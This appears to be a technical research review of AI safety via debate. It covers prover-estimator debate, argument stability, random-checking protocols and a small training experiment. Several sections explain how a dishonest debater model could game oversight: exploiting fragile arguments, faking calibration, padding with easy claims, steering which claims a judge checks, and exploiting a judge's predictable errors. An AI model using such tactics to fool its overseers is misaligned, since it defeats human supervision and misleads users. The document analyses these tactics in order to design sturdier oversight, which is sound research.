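A claim can also be robust while its denial is fragile. "This program has a bug" is true if any one function fails. If three functions fail, an estimator can make the claim look false only by denying all three failures, so ρ is 1. "This program has no bug" is true only if every function works, so ρ equals the number of functions. An honest prover can easily defend the first claim under these rules but will struggle to defend the second, which is often what a supervisor wants to know.

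### When every step is necessary

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for training grows like ρ^d, compared with q^d for random search. When every subclaim is necessary, ρ equals q, so training has no advantage over random search. With four necessary subclaims per level and ten levels, both methods need about a million debates.

The prover can't avoid this by dividing the proof differently. It could present a 1,024-step proof in a single level, with ρ = 1,024, or halve it ten times, with ρ = 2 at each level. The second option is no more robust, because the values of ρ multiply across levels and 2^10 is also 1,024. Robustness depends on how many steps could contain a single fatal error, and grouping the steps differently doesn't change that number.

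Even if trainers set a low ρ, the estimator can do better by rejecting a correct but fragile argument. Take ρ = 2 and a single round in which an honest prover offers a correct proof with 1,000 necessary steps. If the estimator accepts the conclusion, the prover earns the initial reward of 0.25. If the estimator instead gives the conclusion 0% and predicts that exactly one step is false, with every step equally likely to be the false one, its probabilities are consistent and the prover gains nothing in the round. Each step then has a probability of 99.9%, so the prover's bet on a true step earns 0.001. The estimator therefore does 0.249 better by rejecting the true conclusion than by accepting it.

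### The error in the 2025 version

In the paper's original version, the estimator took the subclaims in order and gave each a probability conditional on the answers already drawn for earlier ones. When the prover picked a subclaim, its conditional probability became the starting point for the next round. The 2020 conditioning rule also used conditional probabilities, but a bet under that rule stood only if the assumption was true. Under the 2025 rules, the assumption came from a random draw, and the bet stood even if the draw was wrong.

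For example, a prover could exploit this when a number has a factor in one of two intervals and neither side knows which. The prover claims that both intervals are "clear", meaning they contain no factor. The estimator sensibly gives this conclusion a probability of 0% and each interval a 50% chance of being clear. If the first draw is "clear", the estimator's conditional probability that the second interval is clear is 0%. But the draw contains no information about where the factor really is, so the second interval is still clear half the time. The prover picks that interval, bets that 0% is too low, and gains 0.5 on average. If the first draw is "not clear", the conditional probability is 100%, and the prover gains the same amount on average by betting that it is too high.

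The prover earns this money while knowing nothing about where the factor is. The estimator could avoid the loss by treating the two answers as independent, but it would then assign a 25% probability to a conclusion that both sides know is false.

The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities instead. A subclaim's marginal probability is its chance of being true, averaged over the possible answers to the other subclaims. In the example, it is 50% for each interval whatever the draws are, so the prover has nothing to bet against.

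This correction made stability much harder to achieve. The 2025 definition considered only errors that stay small whatever the earlier answers are, which prevents mistakes from clustering. A majority of many subclaims can then be more reliable than any one of them, so the definition could require ρ = 1/2, meaning that an error shrinks by half as it passes from the subclaims to the claim. With marginal probabilities, the estimator can assign probability e to a whole sensitive block failing together. The claim then also fails with probability e, so ρ can't be below 1, which means that errors can't be guaranteed to shrink as they pass up to the claim.

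The training signal was also larger under the original theorem. For a question n bits long, the honest prover would receive about 1/n even if the full argument had n² or n³ steps, as long as enough independent evidence supported each step. Under the corrected theorem, the signal depends on how fragile the argument is.

### Can independent evidence make an argument stable?

One way to make a claim less fragile is to give several reasons for it, each sufficient alone, and decide the claim by majority. A claim that needs five steps has a ρ of 5, while a claim with five separate reasons, all true, has a ρ of 5/3 because an estimator must deny three of them to overturn it.

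The 2025 paper generalized this idea by adapting a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The adapted method replaces each question for human judgment with many questions about separate pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote, then repeats the copying and voting at every layer of the argument. The amount of evidence multiplies with each layer, so with five copies per layer and ten layers, each original question would need 5^10 pieces of evidence, or nearly 9.8 million.

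With voting, the debaters argue about whether most of the evidence is favorable instead of whether the original claim is true. The answer settles the original claim only if the pieces of evidence are rarely misleading all at once. Suppose each piece is wrong 10% of the time. If mistakes are independent, a majority of five is wrong about 0.9% of the time, and a majority of 25 less than once in a million. If all 25 pieces come from the same dataset and are right or wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If there is even a 1% chance of a fault that makes most pieces wrong together, the error rate can't fall below 1%, however many pieces the prover adds.

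Trainers who use voting therefore need independence for safety as well as for usefulness. If the evidence shares a hidden fault, the debate can reward a false answer even when everyone follows the rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and caution that trainers can't establish independence by asking the human judges about each piece of evidence separately. Trainers would need to know how the evidence was produced. For example, two studies with different authors and methods may still draw on the same patients. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge could accurately say if three pieces of evidence are independent. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* tries to formalize the problem, but its writer doesn't work on debate and posted it partly to have specialists check it.

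People usually deal with such ignorance by assuming independence until they learn otherwise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this habit intuitively compelling and often successful, but "completely informal". Assuming independence is riskier in a debate because the prover selects the evidence, and a dishonest prover has an incentive to choose pieces that share a fault the judge won't notice.

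Under the corrected definition, voting also doesn't help a long chain of necessary steps. Suppose each of 1,000 steps rests on a majority of 25 pieces of evidence. The estimator can pick one step at random and say that 13 of its 25 pieces are wrong. The conclusion then always fails, but each piece is wrong with a probability of only 13 in 25,000. That makes ρ about 1,923, which is nearly twice as bad as without voting. In doubly-efficient debate, voting on each step made procedures more robust because different people's answers varied independently, but in prover-estimator debate, the estimator can say that the errors cluster. Several lines of evidence help if each supports the whole conclusion, but not if each supports only a single step in the chain.

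### What Barnes wanted solved

In a comment on the forum post that introduced prover-estimator debate, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving, asked whether she had already expected obfuscated arguments to threaten only completeness, the ability of an honest debater to win with a true claim. Barnes replied that she had always seen them as a completeness problem, and that she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

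The 2020 post supports her account. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to accept a long, correct argument that depends on every step while rejecting an equally long one with a flaw nobody can find. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both, and prover-estimator debate does something close to that. Its soundness theorem is still an advance, since the earlier rules rewarded the flawed argument, but an honest debater with the long, correct argument is hardly better off than before.

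Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer that a fragile argument deserves suspicion when its steps depend on fuzzy human judgments. Scientists who combine many studies routinely drop each one in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds, and they distrust a result that depends on a single study. This is a good reason to doubt a claim supported by 50 of 99 studies. It is less persuasive for a contract or a computer program, where one bad clause or function can do serious harm. A supervisor can't make either one robust by deciding to tolerate a few mistakes in it.

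They also stress that stability matters for usefulness and not for safety, because an honest estimator can still win against an unstable false argument. The theorem does keep a frequently wrong prover from earning as much as an honest one earns on stable arguments, so trainers can detect a problem from the average reward. But suppose a tenth of the training questions have only unstable arguments. On those questions an estimator can hold down the prover's reward whichever answer the prover gives, so the prover has little reason to be right. The lower average reward won't show a user which answers belong to that tenth. The distinction between usefulness and safety therefore holds only if trainers discard such a system or find another way to identify the questions it can't be trusted on.

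For mathematics, the July 2026 version suggests handing steps to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. This would remove much of the difficulty, because Lean can check a proof with 100,000 steps as easily as a judge checks a leaf. The whole proof becomes one subclaim, and its length no longer affects ρ. Lean would help less in the physics debates. It could confirm a derivation of Bernoulli's principle, but somebody would still have to judge whether the principle applies to the two pipes in the question.

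Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, and she thought it plausible that her recipe for building them fails under fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is organized. An obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error over many leaves, she noted, which is easy with prime factors but may often be hard in ways that people can recognize. She suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about a primality test to see what obstacles arise. She also wondered whether the honest debaters in her experiments could have made more use of independent lines of evidence.

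She also hoped for a protocol that distinguishes arguments whose flaws, if any, the debaters could find from arguments whose flaws they couldn't. Prover-estimator debate treats both kinds alike. The proof behind a primality test is an example of the first kind, and the claim that no interval contains a factor is an example of the second.

Stability alone is also not enough. Irving required stability, compactness, and a prover that can answer its own subclaims correctly. Without the last requirement, he pointed out, a mathematician could rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form with plenty of redundancy, and the argument would count as stable. But the prover would not know how to answer the subclaims about the rewritten problem.

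Nobody knows how many true claims meet all three requirements. Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the textbook's proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which approach is more natural. Experts can easily judge this, but Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence for their judgment would look like.

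### Checking at random instead

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol, which needs no stated probabilities, explicitly rejects fragile arguments. Alice, who defends a claim, marks each of its subclaims true or false. Her opponent, Bob, calculates the fractional block sensitivity from those answers, and Alice loses immediately if it exceeds a threshold ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

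Bob can pick some subclaims with higher probability than others. He gives each subclaim a weight so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and he makes the total weight as small as possible. This minimum total equals the fractional block sensitivity, by linear programming duality. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose a claim about a drug requires that the main trial was properly randomized and that at least two of three follow-up studies succeeded. Alice says all four subclaims are true. A false statement about the trial would overturn the claim by itself, so the trial gets a weight of 1. Overturning the claim through the follow-ups would take two false statements, so each follow-up gets a weight of 1/2. The total is 2.5, which is also ρ. Bob examines the trial with probability 40% and each follow-up with probability 20%.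 If the claim is false, he has at least a 40% chance of examining a false answer, whether it is about the trial or the follow-ups. With equal probabilities, his chance would be only 25% if the only false answer was about the trial.

The general guarantee follows from the same weights. If Alice's claim is false but her answers imply that it is true, the false answers among them form a sensitive block. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. He then faces a false claim one level down and has at least the same chance again. After d levels,

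P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and two levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 16 chance of catching a lie, so 72 debates on the same question will catch it with 99% probability. An honest Alice never loses if her argument is sufficiently robust and she knows the answers to its subclaims.

The calculation assumes that the judge is always right about a leaf. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, an honest Alice will lose at least one of the 72 debates about half the time. A liar would lose at least 6% of debates instead of 1%, so trainers could still tell the two apart by counting losses, but they would need more debates to be sure.

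Both protocols need a number of debates that grows roughly like ρ^d. They differ in what they guarantee.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Where the guarantee holds | On average over questions | On every question |
| When honesty is the best policy | When the prover commits first and the estimator responds well | Whatever the opponent does |
| What the opponent needs | Probabilities that this prover can't tell from the truth | An understanding of how the subclaims support the claim |
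| What happens to a fragile argument | The guaranteed reward disappears | The debater who offers it loses at once |

The guarantee for every question matters most for the rare lies that a guarantee about averages can miss. Under Li and colleagues' rules, each of those lies has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of being exposed, and trainers can raise that chance by repeating debates on the questions they care about most.

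Honesty is a dominant strategy (best whatever the other player does), so trainers don't have to keep adapting Bob to each new version of Alice, as they do with an estimator. Bob can even be a short program if the rule for combining subclaims is simple enough.

This result also supports Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that a judge can trust an argument only if random search would have found its flaws. Li and colleagues replace random search with a carefully weighted search and give an exact measure of robustness, but the arguments that pass are still those that are small or robust.

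### Why other rules can't do much better

Li and colleagues prove, under an assumption that all earlier theory on debate shares, that no protocol can check these arguments with far fewer human judgments. In the proof, the judge sees the whole argument and has help from an honest Bob, and the two can choose each question based on the earlier answers.

Suppose they ask at most m questions about an argument whose leaves are all true, and ask about some leaves more often than others. Sensitivity multiplies across levels, so the whole argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ^d. Sensitive blocks of leaves can therefore be drawn at random so that each leaf is in the chosen block at most 1/ρ^d of the time. On average, the m questions hit the chosen block at most m/ρ^d times, so there is at least one block that they hit no more often than that.

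Now imagine a world in which people would answer differently about the leaves in that one block and identically about everything else. The conclusion is false in this world, but the judge and Bob can't notice unless they ask about the block. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both worlds, they need

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d.

For a claim with 66 supporting studies out of 99, the judge needs at least four questions to be right 90% of the time, and eight of Bob's random checks are enough. For a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, the judge needs at least 800 questions, which saves little work over reading the whole proof.

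The bound applies to a particular argument, so a prover may still do better by finding a more robust argument for the same conclusion. It also requires every leaf to be a different question, because one answer would settle a thousand copies of the same question.

The most important assumption is that human judgment is a black box. The judge and Bob can learn how people would answer a question only by asking it, and one answer reveals nothing about the others. This lets the proof change the answers in one block without changing the rest.

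Real judgments are rarely so unconnected. Chen and colleagues show how much structure could help in an extreme case, where the answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Changing a few values of such a polynomial requires changing many others. An AI system with limited computation can then prove the result of a long calculation to a judge who looks up just one answer, even if the result depends on all of them. Chen and colleagues see this as a first step toward sources of answers that a simple machine learning model could learn. People's opinions don't follow a known polynomial. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open whether weaker structure would be enough.

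The proof also counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, so it doesn't cover a Bob who already knows what people would say. Such a Bob can sometimes go straight to the false step, as in the prime-counting debate, where he knows the true count for every interval. Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't use this ability. A protocol that did would come closer to Barnes's second hope, but it would have to avoid giving a liar the advantage whenever Bob doesn't know where the flaw is.

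## How can a debater game the scoring?

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for a debater stating its belief about a single claim, but only if the judge will check that claim whatever the debater says, the judge will decide it correctly, and the debater wants only a good score. If any of these conditions fails, the debater can benefit from lying. It can also benefit from lying when trainers reward calibration instead of using a proper score.

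### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A debater who states the overall rate for every claim stays calibrated only while that rate stays the same. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomizes can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes. They describe forecasting as a game against Nature. The forecaster has to randomize because Nature could otherwise make a claim false whenever the forecaster gives it more than 50% and true whenever it doesn't.

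One way to do this uses only the record of earlier forecasts, so the forecaster never has to read the claims. The forecaster states only multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each. If the tally for some number has no error, the forecaster states that number. Otherwise, two neighboring numbers must be off in opposite directions. Say that claims given 60% have come true too often, and claims given 70% too rarely. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, favoring the one with the smaller accumulated error. A true claim improves the record at 70% and worsens it at 60%, while a false claim does the reverse. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel whether the claim is true or false.

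A debater would have to see the verdicts on many earlier claims to use this method. Still, because the method exists, a good calibration record is no evidence that a debater knows the subject.

The missing ingredient shows up when the average Brier penalty is split in two, as Foster and Hart (2023) do. Suppose a debater gives probability p to n_p of T claims, and a fraction a_p of those are true. The average penalty is K + R, where

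K = Σ (n_p/T) × (p − a_p)² and R = Σ (n_p/T) × a_p(1 − a_p).

K measures miscalibration. R measures how far each group mixes true claims with false ones. If a fraction ā of all T claims are true, R equals ā(1 − ā) minus

Σ (n_p/T) × (a_p − ā)².

Statisticians call this last quantity resolution. It is large when the debater assigns very different probabilities to true and false claims. Foster and Hart give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, and another always says 50%. K is zero for both, so a reward based on K alone would score them equally, but R is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

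Many calibration measures give a better score to an ignorant forecaster than to an informed one. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the error under any measure known before theirs, whatever the outcomes. The most common measure, expected calibration error, groups claims by stated probability and averages, over all claims, the gap between that probability and the fraction of the group that is true. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states them exactly almost never repeats a number, so each claim forms its own group, and the fraction true is 0 or 1. This forecaster's average error is about 48 percentage points. With 10,000 claims, a forecaster who always says 50% has an expected error of about 0.4 points.

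The simplest remedy is to base the reward on the whole Brier score. This penalizes even an honest debater for uncertainty that nobody could remove, such as 0.25 for every coin flip, so a high penalty may mean either that the debater is ignorant or that the claims are hard. If two debaters state probabilities for the same claims, trainers can avoid this problem by comparing their scores, because the shared uncertainty cancels.

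### Lying to repair the record

Calibration tests can also reward a forecaster for misstating what it knows. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) considers claims that arrive in threes: one about a coin flip, one that is certainly false, and one that is certainly true. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 1,000 groups, the number of heads will typically differ from 500 by a dozen or so, and this difference counts as calibration error.

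A dishonest forecaster can remove the error. It gives 50% to the claim it knows is false whenever the coin claim turns out true, and to the claim it knows is true whenever the coin claim turns out false. Exactly half of its 50% claims are then true, so its calibration is perfect. The lie still worsens its Brier score, doubling the average penalty from 0.25 to 0.5 per group.

Haghtalab and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in every existing measure they examined, except proper scores. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes another incentive to misreport, which arises in some measures that judge forecasts by how well people do when they act on them. These measures can reward a forecaster for hedging against uncertainty that may only arise later.

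Haghtalab and colleagues address this by measuring the error on a random subset of the claims. The forecaster no longer knows which past misses will count, so it can't reliably cancel them. With this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is within a constant factor of the best achievable.

Hartline and colleagues' measure removes the constant factor for forecasters who state all their probabilities before seeing any outcomes.

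1. Pick a random cutoff between 0 and 1, and split the claims into those with stated probabilities below it and the rest.
2. In each group, take the difference between the sum of the stated probabilities and the number of true claims, and square it.
3. Add the two squares, divide by T², and average over all possible cutoffs.

If the outcomes are independent, the expected square for a group is the squared bias of the stated probabilities plus the sum of p(1 − p) over the group's claims, where p is now the true probability. A forecaster can move a claim into the other group by misstating its probability, but the claim's p(1 − p) moves with it, so the sum over both groups stays the same. Misstating probabilities can therefore change the expected total only through the bias, which is zero when the forecaster is honest.

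Debaters usually learn some outcomes before they state later probabilities. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that in this setting no measure can be exactly truthful and still tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. For example, a forecaster might face ten coin flips followed by ten claims that are certainly true. One time in 1,024, all ten flips come out false, and an honest forecaster will have said 50% for ten claims that were all false. If it also says 50% for the last ten claims, half of its 50% claims will be true and its record will look perfectly calibrated. Gokul and colleagues also show that adding a small amount of squared error to a suitable calibration measure makes the possible gain from lying shrink almost exponentially as the number of claims grows.

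Even a truthful calibration measure barely rewards knowledge. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the two-group measure gives an honest forecaster an expected error of 0.00241 over 100 claims, compared with 0.00250 for one who always says 50%. This difference is small relative to the random variation in a single batch. Such a measure is useful for auditing a debater, but a proper score is a better reward for training one.

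### Padding a bad argument with easy claims

Averaging scores across claims lets a debater hide bad forecasts among good ones. Suppose an argument rests on ten disputed claims. Five are true, but nobody can tell which five. An honest debater gives each claim 50%, and a dishonest one gives each 90%. The dishonest debater then adds 90 easy claims, such as simple sums, which both debaters correctly give 100%.

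| | Ten disputed claims | With 90 easy claims added |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest debater's calibration error | 40 points | 4 points |
| Dishonest debater's average Brier penalty | 0.41 | 0.041 |
| Honest debater's average Brier penalty | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Dishonest debater's extra penalty in total | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A trainer who compared average scores across debates would prefer the liar who padded the debate with easy claims, at 0.041, to an honest debater who argued only about the ten claims that matter, at 0.25. The proper score doesn't prevent this, because the liar stated its real beliefs about the easy claims and chose them because they were easy.

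Using each debater's total penalty instead of its average creates the opposite problem, because every uncertain claim adds to the total and a debater does best by saying as little as possible. Scoring both debaters on the same claims and rewarding the difference avoids both problems, since easy claims add nothing to the difference. But if the judge checks only one random claim per debate, padding still makes the difference harder to detect. It would raise the number of debates needed for the difference to reach twice its standard error from about 25 to nearly 290.

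A better approach is to choose claims according to how much the conclusion depends on them, as Li and colleagues' protocol does. The protocol gives irrelevant claims no weight, so the opponent never examines them. The debater could make the 90 easy claims formally necessary by arguing that the bridge is safe only if all the sums are right too. But each claim would then add 1 to the argument's fragility, and the debater would probably exceed the threshold and lose. However, this approach requires the opponent to work out how the conclusion depends on every claim.

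### Playing for a prize or a verdict

When the better score wins the whole debate, a debater can gain by exaggerating. In Witkowski and colleagues' example, a forecaster in this position believes an event is 80% likely and faces an opponent who says 90%. Rewarding the difference between the two scores removes the incentive to exaggerate. If her reward is the opponent's Brier penalty minus her own, she can expect to gain 0.01 by honestly saying 80% and to lose 0.0125 by saying 95%.

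Witkowski and colleagues credit this use of differences to Kilgour and Gerchak, who in 2004 proposed paying each forecaster their own score minus the average of everyone else's. Dividing each score by the total doesn't work, because the total depends on the outcome, so forecasters can gain by shifting their reports toward the less likely outcome.

The remedy is easy to apply when training two debaters, because trainers can use the difference in their scores directly as the reward. It is harder to apply when trainers have to pick a single winner, for instance to decide which of many debaters to keep. To keep debaters honest, the contest then has to choose its winner by lottery. In Witkowski and colleagues' basic version, the best of n entrants wins with a probability of at most 2/n, which is 2% with 100 debaters. They also propose holding a separate lottery for each claim and giving the prize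 to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of claims grows, this method becomes nearly certain to pick the best forecaster, but only if the claims are independent. If the claims are all true or all false together, the extra ones add no information, and no contest can reliably identify the best forecaster.

The log score also can't be used in these contests because its penalties have no upper limit, even though it suits long debates better than the Brier score.

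A debater may also have a stake in the verdict, as it will if trainers reward it for persuading the judge. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) study forecasters who have a stake in the decision that their reports influence, and show that the decision maker can't guarantee truthful reports. The decision maker must trade off how much influence to give the reports, how much to spend on rewards, and how much manipulation to accept.

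A simple calculation shows how the trade-off works. Suppose the judge's chance of accepting a conclusion equals the probability x that the debater states for it, and acceptance is worth 0.1 to the debater on the Brier scale. A debater who believes p will choose x to maximize

0.1x − (x − p)²,

which gives x = p + 0.05. It therefore adds five percentage points to its real belief, as long as there is room. To cut this to one point, trainers would have to make the score five times as large or give the stated probability a fifth of the influence. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that the quadratic score, which is the Brier score in another form, keeps manipulation as low as possible in the worst case.

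### Choosing which claims the judge scores

The judge checks only a few leaves, so a debater can gain by influencing which ones. Suppose the judge checks whichever of two leaves has the lower stated probability. One leaf has a 50% chance of being true, and the other is certainly true. An honest debater states 50% and 100%, so the judge checks the uncertain leaf and the debater gets a Brier penalty of 0.25. A dishonest debater states 99% for the uncertain leaf and 98% for the certain one. The judge then checks the certain leaf and finds it true, so the debater gets a penalty of only 0.0004.

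Economists and computer scientists know this problem from forecasts that guide decisions. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays for improvements to the forecast, but it can score the forecast only for the option it chooses.

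If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't changed the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for having corrected the solar forecast. The expert isn't penalized for the lie about wind because nobody will ever test it.

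Othman and Sandholm discovered this difficulty in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes their result as showing that a decision maker who relies on one forecaster and a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can't be sure of identifying and taking the best option without some randomness. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that the decision maker can restore honesty by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by the chance of the option chosen. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for all the questions if any question might be graded and the less likely ones count for proportionally more.

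In the example with two leaves, the judge could check the lower-rated leaf 95% of the time and the higher-rated leaf 5% of the time. If each penalty is divided by the probability of checking that leaf, each debater's expected penalty is the same as if the judge had checked both leaves. It is 0.25 for the honest debater and 0.49 for the dishonest one.

The correction makes the reward much noisier. When the judge checks the dishonest debater's doubtful leaf, it multiplies the penalty by 20, to 19.6 if the leaf is false. In a tree with a million leaves, each with an equal chance of being checked, the judge would have to multiply every penalty by a million, and almost every debate would end at a leaf that reveals nothing. Honesty would still be the best policy on average, but trainers would have to run about as many debates as with random search to see the benefit.

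Prover-estimator debate handles selection differently. The estimator states the probabilities, and the prover chooses which ones to bet against. If the estimator says 99% for the doubtful leaf, a prover who knows the real chance is 50% bets that this is too high and gains 0.49 on average. The estimator can't use the certain leaf as a decoy, because the prover chooses the leaf. This works without random checks, but only against misstatements the prover can recognize.

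### Doubting everything

An estimator can give every claim 50% without learning anything about the subject. In a debate with a true conclusion and a stable argument, it scores worse this way than it would by being honest. The earlier example with ρ = 2 and two rounds shows how much worse. Each claim in that example holds if at least three of its four subclaims are true, and all four are. The prover bets "too low" throughout against any estimator that expresses doubt.

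| Estimator's policy | Initial reward | Round 2 | Round 1 | Leaf | Prover's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the truth | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Gives the conclusion 50% and stays consistent | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Treats every claim as a separate coin flip | 0.0625 | −0.047 | −0.094 | 0.5 | 0.422 |

The estimator in the last row contradicts itself. It gave the claim 50% a round earlier, but four coin flips produce at least three successes only 31% of the time. The prover bets "too low" in each round, which loses a little, and recovers the loss at the leaf. A prover that recognized the pattern could bet "too high" in both rounds and "too low" at the leaf, and average 0.70. The checks between rounds therefore penalize an estimator for careless doubt before the judge has seen anything.

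Consistent doubt draws a smaller penalty, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues' completeness theorem shows that it can't beat honesty when the argument is stable. It can beat honesty when the argument is too fragile for the chosen ρ, as with the proof that needs 1,000 steps.

Trainers can fix this by raising ρ. Suppose every claim in the two-round example needed all four of its subclaims. An estimator that consistently denied the conclusion would receive a penalty of 0.0625 at the leaf for any ρ. An honest estimator's penalty would be 0.125 at ρ = 2 but only 0.0156 at ρ = 4, so honesty would again be the better policy. However, raising ρ from 2 to 4 would also cut an honest prover's reward to an eighth of what it was.

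### A judge with predictable errors

These remedies don't help if the judge makes errors that a debater can predict. A reader of the forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* asked what would happen if people tended to rate positively worded claims as probable and negatively worded ones as improbable. The prover could exploit this habit because it writes the subclaims and picks where to continue. The estimator could predict the judge's answers instead of the truth, but if those answers are inconsistent, the prover can catch the estimator either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting itself.

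Suppose a judge accepts "every test passes" 90% of the time and "no test fails" 30% of the time, although the two mean the same thing. The estimator has to give the claim a probability before it knows which wording the prover will use, so its safest choice is 60%. The prover can then use the positive wording and bet "too low", or use the negative wording and bet "too high". Either way, the estimate is 30 percentage points from the judge's acceptance rate. The estimator can correct its estimate in the last round before the leaf, where the weight is 1/2 when ρ is 2, but it loses 0.15. In a five-round debate, the initial reward for a right answer is only 0.0156, so the prover has much more to gain from finding inconsistent wordings than from answering correctly.

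The soundness proof assumes this problem doesn't arise. At one step, it replaces the verdict that the true subclaims imply with the right answer to the claim itself. That step is valid only if every way of breaking up the claim leads to the same answer, which isn't true with this judge.

Irving largely conceded the point. He described debate as a shortcut for a much larger computation, in which someone would follow every branch of the argument. For debate to be safe, that computation has to stay safe under small changes, and training has to produce answers that match it. A systematically biased judge can break the first condition even if the debaters play exactly as the rules intend. He called this a big issue and suggested that some protocols might be robust to some kinds of error.

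*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. The debater who attacks a claim may overrule the judge on up to that fraction of questions. If neither debater has any limit on computation, the defender can win exactly when it has an argument that survives that many errors. To keep the attacker from inventing objections to suit the moment, a saved copy of it decides which answers to overrule, and trainers reset the copy after each question. They also test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many.

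Even with this protection, a true claim about a narrow subject can lose. One reader of the post considered debates about whether a given computer program ever stops running. The relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so the attacker could overrule every one of them and stay within its allowance.

The post itself raises a harder problem. The fraction depends on which questions trainers count. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but the debaters could steer nearly every debate toward those questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same problem in AI systems that do safety research, because optimization concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Trainers could instead count the questions their debaters produce, which they can observe. They would then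 have to assume that the judge is right about nearly all of those, and recheck that assumption whenever the debaters learned to ask different ones.

Nobody has a good way to choose ε, since measuring it requires right answers to compare with the judge's. A reply under the post suggests estimating it by having teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions. The other suggestion there is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This second method would base the level of protection on how much usefulness developers are willing to give up, even if the judge's real error rate is higher.

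## Can language models be trained to play under these rules?

Nobody has yet shown that language models can be trained to play under these rules. In the first attempt, which Guan and Hou published in 2026, neither the prover nor the estimator clearly improved. But they used small models and changed the estimator's reward, so their result is weak evidence about the defense itself. Other researchers have had mixed success training models to state better probabilities. Correcting a model's average overconfidence is fairly easy, but it is much harder to teach the model which of its claims are false.

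### Guan and Hou's experiment

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the judge at the leaves. They checked each leaf several times and took the majority verdict.

The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After every batch of debates, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to lower its Brier penalty on subclaims that the stronger models had labeled true or false. After every fifth batch, they updated the prover by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. They also penalized the prover for drifting from the original model. Training lasted at most 100 iterations, so the prover received at most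 20 updates.

The estimator's Brier penalty fluctuated widely. It did not reach some of the worst values seen with untrained models, but it never improved steadily, and the estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs hardly changed. Guan and Hou concluded that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Runs with Llama models of three and eight billion parameters did no better, though 120 iterations with the larger model took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

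A transcript from the three-billion-parameter run suggests one reason. The first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the leaf wasn't directly connected to that subclaim, so even a perfect verdict on the leaf would give no information about the original answer. The estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% at every level, although it was given the whole passage.

### How much the failure shows

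Under the protocol, the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's, and a claim's truth affects the rewards only at the leaf. Guan and Hou instead gave the estimator a Brier penalty for every labeled subclaim. This gave it more information than the protocol would, but removed the bets. The estimator was not penalized for contradicting itself from one level to the next, and the Brier score barely penalizes a slight overstatement.

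The labels also came from judges far more capable than the debaters, the reverse of the usual arrangement, and these judges could have answered the original questions themselves. Researchers need correct answers to measure success, but to test the protocol they must use those answers in the rewards only at the leaves.

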